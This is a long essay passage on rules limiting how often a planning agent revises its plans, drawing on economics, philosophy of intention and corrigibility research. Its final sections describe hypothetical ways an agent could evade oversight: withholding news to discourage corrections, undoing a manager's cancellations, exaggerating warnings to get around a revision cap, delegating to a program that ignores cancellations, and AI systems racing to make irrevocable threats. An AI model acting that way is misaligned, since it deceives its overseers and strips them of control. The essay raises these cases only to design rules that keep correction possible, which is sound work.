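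A price on revisions is therefore the better rule when bad reasons to revise feel weaker to the agent than good ones, and a cap is safer when nobody can be sure of that. If an outsider could check each reason, a threshold rule that allowed only the good ones would earn 20 in both cases. Choosing a rule is harder when only the agent knows why it wants to revise.

### How much freedom to leave when nobody can check the reasons

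Amador and colleagues study this problem with a saver who has a fixed sum to spend over two periods. Before the first period, the saver wants to maximise the expected value of

θ*U*(spending now) + *W*(spending later),

where *U* and *W* measure the satisfaction from spending and θ measures how badly the saver will need money in the first period. When that period comes, the saver learns θ but multiplies the second term by β, a number below 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to spend. Nobody else can observe θ, so no rule can refer to it. The saver can only decide beforehand which amounts to rule out.

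For example, suppose a saver has £900 to spend over this month and next, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. Suppose also that θ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. In a month of average need, when θ is 1, the saver planned to spend £450 but will want to spend £500. In a month of the greatest need, when θ is 1.5, the saver planned to spend £540 but will want to spend £587.

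A tempted saver with a θ of 1 behaves like an untempted one with a θ of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which might be a genuine need. But a tempted saver with a θ above 1.2 behaves like an untempted one with a θ above 1.5, which is higher than θ ever gets. Savers in this range always want to spend more than any real need could justify, so letting them choose different amounts has no benefit.

Amador and colleagues show that the limit should start to bind even lower, at the value θₚ where

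θₚ/β = the average of θ among savers at or above θₚ.

In the example, θₚ is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the values from 1 to 1.5 both equal 1.25. The best rule allows any spending up to £500 and requires keeping at least £400. This is £50 too lenient when θ is 1 and £40 too strict when θ is 1.5. A stronger temptation makes the best rule less flexible. If β falls to 0.5, the best rule fixes spending at £450 whatever the need.

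A minimum level of savings is the best possible rule only if greater needs do not become rarer too quickly. Formally, if *f* is the density of θ and *F*(θ) is the probability of a need no greater than θ, then (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) + *F*(θ) must keep rising until θ reaches θₚ. When β is 0.8, a 1 per cent increase in θ may reduce the density by at most about 6 per cent. If the density falls faster, the saver can do better by also banning a middle range of spending. Savers who would have chosen an amount in that range must then spend either the amount at its bottom or the amount at its top. Most of them have needs near the bottom of the range, so they spend less, which is what the saver wanted beforehand.

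The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the simple rule is a spending cap. It could also apply to a manager who suspects that a planning agent overestimates the benefit of changing the plan. The manager would allow small changes and cap large ones, which limits how far the agent may depart from the plan but not how often.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, show that two of these results from Amador and colleagues can fail. The first is that when θ has only two possible values, the best rule never involves "money burning", which means destroying some of the saver's money. The second is that savers with the greatest needs always end up on the budget line, with nothing destroyed. Their earlier working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), traces the error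 to a hidden assumption that the saver always withdraws something in every period. When the best contract leaves a period with nothing, it can include a penalty for large early withdrawals. In the £900 example, the logarithm makes a month without money infinitely bad, so the £500 limit stands. In other cases, the best rule may include a revision price, even if nobody receives the money.

### When a need today predicts a need tomorrow

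Governments have adopted many rules of this kind. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) reports that 80 countries limited their own deficits, debt or spending in 2009, up from seven in 1990. Some of these rules have formal escape clauses, while France and Germany abandoned their rules in 2003.

Halac and Yared model a government that borrows too much and alone knows how urgent its spending needs are. If each year's needs are independent of the last year's, the best rule chosen at the outset is a debt limit, and the government would choose the same rule again at the start of any later year. If needs persist, a government that may rewrite its rule every year still chooses a simple debt limit, based on its current debt and last year's needs. But a rule fixed permanently at the outset can do better by using future consequences to discourage the government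 from misstating its needs.

A government that claims an urgent need this year gets a looser rule next year. The looser rule acts as a penalty because, before next year's need is known, the government itself would prefer the tighter one. It expects the penalty to be worse if its claim is false, because when its need is low one year, it will probably be low the next year too, and the government will then overspend for no good reason.

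Under this rule, a year of high need loosens the next year's limits, and a year of low need restores the tighter ones. After a long run of high needs, the government can reach the maximum debt it can carry. The government must also commit to keeping the rule itself, because after a year of high need it would prefer to replace the loose limits with tighter ones. A revision budget that depends on an agent's record has the same problem, since it works only if nobody resets it.

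Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2015), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, reach a similar result for a central bank with private information. The best rule limits the bank to a band of inflation rates that depends on the inflation it promised in the previous period. The bank would keep one particular promise without any restriction, and after making that promise it can have full discretion. The further a promise is from that level, the more the bank gains by breaking it and the narrower the band should be. In extreme cases, the band leaves the bank no choice. The bank can operate the scheme itself by announcing next period's promise.

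### Promises that sometimes lapse

Another group of models limits how often a policymaker starts afresh. Economists had usually assumed either full commitment, where the policymaker chooses a plan once and keeps it forever, or discretion, where it chooses again every period. Schaumburg and Tambalotti model the cases in between. In each quarter, a new central banker takes office with a fixed probability, drops the predecessor's promises and makes the best new plan. Everyone knows this probability. If it is one in six, promises last six quarters on average.

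A simplified two-period model shows why the bank makes these promises. In the model, inflation equals the output gap (how far output is above its normal level) plus the inflation people expect for next period, plus any sudden rise in costs. The bank wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and the output gap over both periods. A rise in costs adds one point to inflation in the first period only.

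A bank that can't make binding promises will return output to normal and inflation to zero in the second period, and everyone expects this. Its best first-period choice is output 0.5 points below normal and inflation of 0.5 points, for a total loss of 0.5. A bank that can make binding promises announces a mild recession for the second period, with output 0.2 points below normal and inflation at −0.2 points. Because people now expect lower inflation, first-period inflation and the output shortfall both drop to 0.4 points, and the total loss falls to 0.4. When the second period arrives, the bank would rather skip the recession, because it has already had the benefit of lower expected inflation.

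If people think the bank will keep its promise with probability *q*, the lowest loss it can achieve is

1/(2 + *q*/2).

A promise with an even chance of surviving therefore gives 56 per cent of the gain from one that is certain to survive. In their full model, Schaumburg and Tambalotti also find that fairly weak commitment achieves most of the gain. Promises that last six quarters on average achieve 75 per cent of it, and promises that last 14 quarters achieve 90 per cent. But their main case gives output fluctuations only about a twentieth of the weight of inflation. With equal weights, promises must last 19 quarters on average to achieve 75 per cent.

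In *Loose Commitment* (revised 2010), Debortoli and Nunes get a less encouraging result for taxes. The government in their model wants to promise low taxes on capital so that people will invest, but once the capital exists, the government is tempted to tax it. The average capital tax is zero with full commitment and about 19 per cent with none. If the government keeps its promises with a probability of 75 per cent each year, so that they last four years on average, the tax is still 13 per cent, and the capital stock is only 31 per cent of the way from its level with no commitment to its level with full commitment.

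The full gain in welfare is worth as much as a permanent 3.65 per cent rise in private consumption. A government that keeps its promises with a probability of 25 per cent obtains only 13 per cent of this, and one at 75 per cent still misses most of it. Debortoli and Nunes tried annual periods and more persistent inflation in the monetary model, but most of the difference between the two models remained. They suggest that monetary and fiscal policy simply differ. (They also credit the monetary model with about 90 per cent of the gains at a probability of 75 per cent. Schaumburg and Tambalotti's own figures are lower, since a quarterly probability of 75 per cent means promises that last only four quarters.)

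A promise can also hold for a fixed time. In *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (Clymo and Lanteri, 2019), each government inherits the policies for the next few years and may choose only the policy for the following year, much as a factory freezes the near-term part of its schedule.

| Model | How long promises last | Share of the gains from full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Schaumburg and Tambalotti, low weight on output | 6 quarters on average | 75% |
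| | 14 quarters on average | 90% |
| Schaumburg and Tambalotti, equal weights | 8 quarters on average | about 50% |
| | 19 quarters on average | 75% |
| Debortoli and Nunes | 16 months on average | 13% |
| | 4 years on average | less than half |
| Clymo and Lanteri | exactly 1 year | about a third |
| | exactly 3 years | about two thirds |

The models differ in too many ways for the table to show whether fixed terms are better than random ones. But Clymo and Lanteri prove that in some economies a short fixed term works as well as full commitment, provided the policies already fixed determine every future quantity that people care about today. Each government then has no reason to depart from the original plan, and the next one inherits the result.

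They also compare plans that state in advance how policy will respond to shocks with plans that name a single policy whatever happens. When public needs change slowly, as they do in American data, the two perform about equally well, because this year's needs are a good predictor of next year's. When needs change unpredictably from year to year, the single-policy plan does much worse. A frozen schedule without exceptions therefore suits an agent whose circumstances change slowly.

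In *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016) estimate how long promises last in practice. They fit a large model of the American economy in which the central bank keeps its previous plan each quarter with some probability and otherwise makes a new one. They estimate that probability at about 80 per cent, which means a new plan every five quarters on average, and they reject both full commitment and discretion. The bank probably made new plans when Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker became chairman, but not when Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke did. It probably also made new plans in the early 1980s, around 1994 and in 2008, when it changed how it conducted or announced policy.

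The estimate depends on the model, because nobody observes the Federal Reserve's plans directly. Debortoli and Lakdawala infer a new plan when the data differ from what the old one implied. They allow for periods of larger economic shocks, which could otherwise look like changes of plan, but they have to assume what the Federal Reserve was trying to achieve. Two earlier studies that compared only full commitment with discretion concluded that discretion fits the data better.

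### Games in which changing one's mind has a price

In the models so far, the rules decide who can commit. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) instead derives this from the costs of changing course. Two players each announce an intended action and may change it as often as they like before a deadline, when their final actions determine their payoffs. Each change has a cost, which is almost zero at the start and rises by the deadline to more than any player could gain from changing. A rising cost fits the distributor's situation better than a fixed one, since moving a delivery does far more harm on Thursday morning than on Monday.

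The player with less to gain from backing down commits first. For example, suppose a firm is considering entering a market and the incumbent threatens a price war. The entrant would save 3 by withdrawing from a price war, while the incumbent would save only 1 by ending it. Once changing a decision costs more than 1, the incumbent won't back down, but the entrant will still withdraw until the cost reaches 3. The entrant can foresee this, so it stays out and there is no price war. If the savings were reversed, the entrant would commit first and the incumbent would let it in.

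Caruana and Einav prove that with two players and two actions, such a game has only one equilibrium in which both players plan rationally from every point onward. This equilibrium doesn't depend on who moves first or exactly when each player can move. A player may still delay a change on purpose, even though waiting raises the cost of changing and both players see every move.

Chances to revise may also arrive at random. In a revision game, players prepare actions before a deadline, can see what the others have prepared, and must carry out whatever they have prepared when time runs out. Two competing firms, for instance, might prepare to limit their output to keep prices high. Each could gain by planning to produce more, but the other would see this and, if it had another chance to revise, would raise its own planned output too.

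As the deadline approaches, the firms are less likely to get another chance to revise, so the threat weakens and they can sustain less restraint. They start with low output and raise it step by step towards the level they would have chosen without cooperation. This works because the temptation to cheat shrinks faster than the restraint does. If the firms could only cooperate fully or not at all, the temptation would stay the same while the threat shrank to nothing, so cooperation would fail near the deadline and therefore at every earlier moment too.

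The right to revise a plan can support cooperation as well as undermine it. If two firms had to fix their output permanently, neither could respond to the other's cheating. But revision supports cooperation only if each firm can see the other's plans. A firm that hid its revisions until the deadline would remove the threat that deters both from cheating.

### Racing to commit first

An agent can change what others do by binding itself, so each agent has a reason to bind itself first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead advanced AI systems to bind themselves before they know enough to do it well. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

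Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, because an agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Thinking longer about the other agent can therefore be a disadvantage, even though both would benefit if they learned more before committing.

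Agents can commit themselves to a conflict even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first system can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33 and the second 67. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, their demands add up to 117, and each is committed to punishing the other for demanding more than a fair share.

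One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents face the pressure to commit early before they are wise enough to do so. A second objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that people can't rewrite their own minds, whereas an AI system might make a credible and permanent commitment by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. A third objection is that an agent so easily rushed would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not rely on it. He presents the whole argument as uncertain.

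One proposed way to make early commitments less final is to keep every commitment provisional for a fixed time, after which each agent confirms or withdraws its own in light of the others'. That would let the two systems discover that their demands add up to 117 before either had to fight. But they could then race to make their final decisions first, and an agent that bound itself outside the scheme would have an advantage over those that stayed in it.

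*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until after committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. There is no generally accepted solution to commitment races yet.

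A strict revision budget would make these races worse if it applied to commitments agents make in ignorance, because the first agent to use up its budget could no longer back down. An agent that can revise freely is less dangerous, but its threats and promises are also less credible.

### What equilibrium models assume

In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the others do. Economists usually work out an equilibrium by assuming that everyone knows the possible actions, payoffs and probabilities, and correctly predicts what the others will do. Commitment races are troubling partly because agents bind themselves before they know any of these things or can predict each other correctly.

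Schaumburg and Tambalotti acknowledge that they assume the central bank's credibility instead of explaining it. The public in their model knows exactly how often promises lapse, so the bank can't improve its reputation by keeping a promise it could have dropped. They think Volcker may have done this when he accepted a deep recession to bring down inflation. To model it, they would have to add a way for the public to learn. Debortoli and Nunes do let the government influence how long its promises last, but only by assuming that promises are more likely to survive when the capital stock is high. The government then encourages more investment, and the average chance that it keeps its promises rises from 50 to 74 per cent.

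Debortoli and Lakdawala test a complete model against data, but when such a model fails, the data don't show whether the commitment rule or some other assumption is wrong. The saver's rule has the same problem. Amador and colleagues note that the distribution of needs could be estimated from what people spend when they can choose freely, if one already knows how they value money and how strongly they are tempted. A saver who spends £500 in the example may have an average need and a β of 0.8, or a need of 1.25 and no temptation. Spending alone can't distinguish these cases, although trials that offer people a commitment device can at least show who wants one.

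## Philosophical arguments for and against keeping to a decision

The saver in the economists' models keeps to a plan because a rule removes the other options, but most decisions leave those options open. If the distributor's agent decides on Monday to deliver on Thursday, it can still switch to Friday when Wednesday comes. Philosophers ask whether the decision itself gives the agent any reason to stay with Thursday, even if it would choose Friday after reconsidering.

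### Why limited reasoners need stable plans

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), starts from two facts about people: deliberation takes time, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan helps with both because it narrows later choices. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and to see a friend that afternoon. The visit rules out the afternoon limousine to the airport, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus. He would lose this advantage if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

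The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs, which suggests that it no longer binds once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this depends on what the person learns. Someone who learns that a plan is impossible must reconsider it, while someone who learns of a further reason in its favour need not. Cases between these two are harder. Suppose you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert and find at the door that the tickets cost more than you expected, though you can afford them. Thinking again might lead you to choose the concert, but it would take time, and you may have arranged the rest of the evening around the theatre. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the better choice would make up for the time and disruption.

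People can't work out every time whether reconsidering is worthwhile, because that itself takes deliberation. They rely on habits that determine which new information makes them reconsider. Bratman therefore assesses the habit rather than each occasion. If a habit's expected long-run effects on what the agent wants are good enough, it is reasonable to follow it even when reconsidering would have been better. These effects include other people's trust. If you rarely reconsider lunch plans, your friends will go further out of their way to meet you.

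J. J. C. Smart had raised a problem for similar theories in ethics. Suppose keeping promises generally has the best consequences, but breaking one particular promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good. Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman avoids the problem by restricting the habits in his theory to cases where it isn't already obvious that reconsidering would be worthwhile. When it is obvious, the agent must reconsider unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement.

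### Whether a decision can be a reason for itself

If deciding to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could create reasons at will. An agent that decided on a whim to send a hospital's fish to the wrong town would then have a reason to do so. Bratman calls this bootstrapping and agrees that it is unacceptable. He holds that intentions supply only "framework reasons", which determine which options are worth considering. A plan to see a friend may rule out taking a limousine, but it adds nothing to the case for seeing the friend. Framework reasons get their force from how well planning as a whole serves the agent's desires.

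So once the distributor's agent has properly reopened the question, the fact that it chose Thursday is not in itself a reason to keep Thursday. The four people the supermarket hired because of that choice still matter, since they would be worse off if the agent changed its decision.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you benefit from deciding to do something but suffer if you do it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will have the money by morning. You are then free not to drink the toxin.

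1. A day's illness is a small price for a million dollars, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention.
2. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change which. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
3. You can foresee this tonight, so you expect to change your mind.
4. If you plan to change your mind, you don't really intend to drink. At most you intend to intend it.
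5. It seems, then, that you can't win the money, although you are able to drink the toxin and would gladly do so for a million dollars.

The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because they would benefit from having it, since reasons for acting constrain intentions as evidence constrains beliefs. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports several philosophers' objection that people can sometimes do this, even rationally, so Kavka's explanation may be too simple.

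The flood-plain government described in the previous section is in the same position, because it gains from announcing its plan but not from carrying it out.

Edward McClennen recommends "resolute choice". A resolute chooser forms the intention to drink and then drinks, because a general policy of carrying out such plans leaves the chooser better off. McClennen thinks Bratman should agree, because Bratman holds that habits of not reconsidering are reasonable when they help people coordinate. Tonight's self needs to coordinate with tomorrow's self, so a habit that wins a million dollars should be reasonable too. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking brings only illness, and his theory allows people to reconsider a plan in obvious cases. His reasonable agent would refuse to drink and, because the agent could foresee this, would never get the money.

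Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, sides with McClennen and starts with a more ordinary case. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested both farms together. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. If he considered the whole course of action, including the promise that would win him the help, he would have sufficient reason to return it and could sincerely say that he would.

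Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the toxin. Suppose you could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into your mouth. The million dollars would make that worthwhile. Deciding to drink gets you the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. His opponent accepts that deciding to drink would be rational if it were possible, but denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier answers that on the opponent's theory, being rational prevents people from getting what they want.

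Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment is whether doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes. So does paying the $100 you offered for something worth that much to you, even if you later realise that the seller would have taken $50. Keeping a promise to meet a friend fails if you had forgotten about an important job interview when you made it. Carrying out an unsuccessful threat usually fails too, because it harms the person who made the threat. An agent that accepted this test and judged each threat separately couldn't sincerely make the threats that drive commitment races.

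The test is more lenient than Gauthier's earlier view. Parfit (2001) recalls that Gauthier once thought it could be rational to act on a useful disposition to ignore threats, even when you know the person threatening you will respond by killing you both. Gauthier later required that you still have reason to believe the disposition has made your life go better.

The revised test has a weakness when agreements are risky. Suppose the distributor agrees in June to buy lettuce in August for £1,000, when the August market price is equally likely to be £900 or £1,300. The agreement saves it £100 on average. But if the price is £900, keeping the agreement leaves the distributor £100 worse off than if it had never agreed, so the test permits it to break the agreement. A seller who knew this would refuse to sign, and the distributor would lose the expected saving. To avoid this, the test would have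 to compare what the parties could expect in June with and without the agreement.

### Resolutions and temptation

Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention that the agent forms partly to hold out against desires it expects to have later. On his account, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the very desires that the agent formed it to resist, whereas philosophers have traditionally equated it with acting against one's own best judgement. Holton would call someone who accepts every argument for vegetarianism but has never tried to give up meat inconsistent but hardly weak-willed, unlike someone who keeps vowing to give it up and gives in at the sight of a steak.

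A resolution to stop smoking seems to involve bootstrapping. This morning's cigarette will give a young and healthy smoker a lot of pleasure and do her almost no harm. Smoking it is reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week but not if she has resolved to stop today, even though the resolution is the only difference between the two cases.

Holton's reply depends on the distinction between reconsidering and revising. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. He compares her situation to living under a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division. Refusing to reconsider smoking is like avoiding long division.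 It makes particular sense under temptation, which tends to distort the judgement the smoker would use to reconsider.

On this approach, Holton thinks that anyone who reconsiders drinking the toxin after receiving the money should decide not to drink it. He finds it less clear whether they should reconsider at all. The intention has already served its purpose, but it also had to withstand the wish to avoid being ill. If people could get food and shelter only through offers like the billionaire's, Holton thinks they would raise their children not to reconsider, and that this habit would be rational.

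Holton also describes a case where refusing to reconsider is just stubborn. Someone resolves, out of curiosity, to go without water for two days. After one day the thirst is far worse than expected. Thirst is the desire this person resolved to resist, so a simple ban on reconsidering would require holding out for another day. Holton makes an exception here because the resolution was trivial and the desire is unusually strong and justified.

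The exception is hard to apply for the person who made the resolution. To know that the thirst is justified and the resolution trivial, the person has to weigh the reasons for drinking, which is already close to reconsidering. A smoker on the third day may also find the craving worse than expected and the resolution silly. Holton leaves the matter to ingrained habit because he thinks anyone deliberating about whether to reconsider has already begun to. A safer exception would depend on something that temptation can't distort. The smoker could agree in advance to reconsider only on a doctor's advice, and the distributor's agent only when the highways authority reports a closed road.

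Other philosophers doubt that resolutions can work as Holton claims. In a later book he added a second intention, not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) makes a similar point about any account with two levels, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that extra reasons for holding out aren't enough. Bales and Handfield (2021) note that once desire and judgement have both shifted, giving in seems rational given the person's present beliefs and desires but irrational given the resolution. They think this puzzle has a simple solution. Hinchman (2017) instead explains the stability of resolutions by people's understanding of their lives as stories. Someone who commits to a course of action expects the story to carry their later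 self along.

Bratman came to think that temptation and the toxin call for different answers. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found resolute choice too rigid, but also rejected the opposite view that people should always follow their present ranking of the options. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he proposed asking how the agent will later feel about the choice. The smoker can expect to regret giving in and to be glad of having held out, which favours keeping the resolution. Someone who has the million dollars and doesn't drink the toxin will have no regrets.

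### A rule for artificial agents

In 1988, Bratman, with David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned his theory into a design for a planning program. The program ignores options that conflict with its plans unless a component called the filter override lets one through for full deliberation. They didn't specify how the override should decide. Cariani points out that the override will make mistakes because it has to use less computation than deliberation. If it predicted the result of deliberation perfectly, the program wouldn't need to deliberate.

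Cariani complains that earlier rules are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. Pollack and Ringuette tested the design in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their override used the threshold *v* from the first section, with value measured in points. Few real tasks have such scores, and the rule can fail even on a grid. If an agent needs only a few more points to reach a target and wants to reach it as soon as possible, it should consider a small hole nearby, even though that hole is worth fewer points than the one it is heading for. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would work for any task but take almost as much computation as deliberating.

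Cariani's own rule uses what he calls known determinants, the parts of an option's desirability that the agent can assess at little or no cost. An option that conflicts with the plan gets through if it is much better than the current choice on at least one of them:

*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current) > τᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ is the option's score on determinant *i*, and each determinant has its own threshold τᵢ. The distributor's agent might set its thresholds at a saving of £100 in fuel or two hours on the road. A route that saves £40 and half an hour wouldn't reopen the plan. One that saves £150 would, although the agent might reject it after considering the supermarket's staff. The rule compares only options that answer the same question, such as which route to take on Thursday.

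Checking each determinant separately keeps the rule easy to apply, but the agent can miss worthwhile combinations of savings. It would never consider a route that saves £90 and 110 minutes, even if the two savings together were worth more than £150 in fuel. Cariani doesn't say how to set the thresholds and calls for simulations to compare the rule with alternatives.

Bratman suggested that designers could give machines whichever habits work best overall, without the exception for obvious cases that he would allow people. His reason was that Smart's problem arises only for an agent that has to justify both the rule and the particular act to itself. This reasoning fits a program that moves tiles on a grid, but it fits an agent built on a language model less well, since such an agent can describe the purpose of its rule and notice when following the rule defeats that purpose.

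### Who may release a promise

Kavka remarks that promising yourself to drink the toxin would help only if you were strange enough never to release yourself from such promises. A promise to someone else binds because the person who made it can't cancel it alone. If the distributor could release itself from its promise to the hospital kitchen, the kitchen would be no more secure than if the distributor had just announced a plan, so the right to release belongs to the kitchen. If the kitchen agrees to Friday, the distributor has changed its plan without breaking its word, and a limit on broken promises shouldn't count the change.

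The law professor Dori Kimel argues that when a promise turns out to be especially burdensome, the relationship between the two parties sometimes gives the person who received it a duty to release the other. He adds that people making promises can protect themselves by promising only to try, or only under stated conditions. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), finds this insufficient, because conditions help only those who foresaw the problem, and because a promise to collect a friend from the airport "unless I come to decide that you are not worth the trouble" isn't a promise at all.

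Bagchi defends fickleness, arguing that because people make commitments with limited knowledge and go on thinking afterwards, they ought to keep revising the values and plans behind those commitments. The change looks sudden to others because they see only the new behaviour, not the reasons that had been building up. People who prize constancy can bind themselves with promises, but others prize reinvention, and Bagchi thinks a liberal state shouldn't use contract law to impose constancy on everyone. Courts therefore need a reason to enforce agreements other than the good it does people to keep their word.

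This doesn't excuse the distributor for leaving the kitchen without fish. Bagchi says that an interest in changing one's mind "does not generate a right to harm others" (quoted in Shawn Bayern's review for Jotwell). Her argument supports making fewer and narrower promises more than it supports breaking them. Part of her argument also applies to software, since a planning agent with incomplete information has the same need to revise its plans, whether or not it has a character to develop.

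### When a change of mind earns trust

In *On the value of changing your mind* (2025), Shields argues that the best sign of a real commitment to truth is a change of mind that responds to evidence and is likely to disadvantage the person, because it leaves the least room for an ulterior motive. One example is the biologist Daniel Bolnick, who discovered that a striking result he had published came from faulty code and asked the journal to retract it. Merely appearing to care about evidence is a weaker sign, since anyone can do it. A company's public relations expert may offer arguments and data as a sincere inquirer would while defending whatever suits the company. Shields's argument gives managers a reason not to take a low number of revisions as a sign of a good agent.

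Shields concludes that an ideal inquirer must have been wrong about something, since a person who has always been right may care about the truth or may just have had interests that never conflicted with it. Similarly, an agent that has never revised a forecast may have been right every time or may have ignored every correction, and a reader can't tell which from the revision count alone.

Frequent changes aren't a good sign either. Shields gives no credit for adopting and dropping views arbitrarily, and a change reveals little about an agent's motives if the agent gives up nothing to make it. A revision price could therefore make each change more informative, as long as the agent actually loses something by revising. A cap has the opposite effect once the agent reaches it, because the agent can no longer show that it would respond to evidence.

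### What imagined cases can establish

One clear case is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The case of the two days without water refutes the rule that people should always keep their resolutions, and the shared harvest case is a serious difficulty for the view that only future consequences matter. But such cases don't show how often exceptions arise. Holton acknowledges that the toxin puzzle is too rare for a habit of drinking toxins to be worthwhile in ordinary life.

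A case also proves little when careful people judge it differently. Gauthier's opponent thinks it is mad to drink the toxin, while Gauthier thinks it is mad not to be the sort of person who would. More detail doesn't help, because they already agree about what would happen and disagree about whether to assess the single act or the way of deciding that leads to it. Appeals to what people would ordinarily say are also difficult to rely on, because philosophers can misdescribe ordinary concepts. *What in the world is weakness of will?* tested the ordinary concept in experiments and concluded that neither Holton nor his critic Alfred Mele had described it quite correctly. Whether people call someone weak-willed seems to depend on several factors rather than a single definition.

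Bratman and Holton both defend the habits they recommend by their long-run results, which can't be measured using imagined cases. Holton acknowledges that he hasn't explored whether will-power brings a general advantage, although his defence depends on there being one. Bratman's theory gives no figure for how resistant to reconsideration a plan should be, because that depends on how quickly circumstances change and how much time and effort it takes to reconsider.

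## Models of correction by a principal and of reversible action

The smoker who resolves to quit answers only to herself, but the distributor's agent also answers to its operations manager, who may order a change for reasons the agent doesn't know or doesn't accept. A limit on changes of mind therefore has to specify whose changes it counts.

### Whose changes use up the budget

If a cap counts the manager's orders, each correction makes the agent harder to correct. With a cap of two changes a week, two minor corrections would stop the manager from cancelling the contaminated lettuce and the agent from rerouting around a closed bridge. A cap that counts only changes the agent starts avoids both problems.

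A compromise would accept every correction but count it toward the agent's limit on changes. The manager could still make corrections, but an agent that wants to keep its own freedom would have a reason to discourage them, perhaps by withholding the news that would prompt them. Even fully exempting corrections from the limit would require a rule that the agent may not use its own changes to reverse the manager's. Otherwise the manager could cancel a stop at noon and the agent could restore it at one without exceeding its limit.

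The exemption works less well if the manager keeps changing their mind. If the manager moves the supermarket's delivery to Friday, back to Thursday and then to Friday again, four people at the supermarket are left idle, but the agent's record is still perfect. The distributor could limit the manager's rearrangements separately, for example by requiring a colleague to confirm the third one, without limiting orders to stop.

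The supermarket might also send an order in the manager's name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It says that building agents that accept legitimate correction but resist misuse is an unsolved problem. It adds that an agent often has several principals, such as its developer, the company that deploys it and its user, and that deciding whose interests come first isn't a purely technical matter.

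Finally, an agent that has used both its changes can try to get the manager to order a third. The manager would want a truthful report that the bridge has closed, but an agent that exaggerates a flood warning to save £40 of fuel has evaded the cap. Penalising the agent for every change it suggests would also deter honest warnings, so it is better to record who proposed each change as well as who ordered it.

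### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible agent must meet at a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
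4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

A cap that counts the manager's corrections violates the first condition. The agent would violate the second by exaggerating a flood warning, and the fourth by handing its routes to a scheduling program that ignored cancellations.

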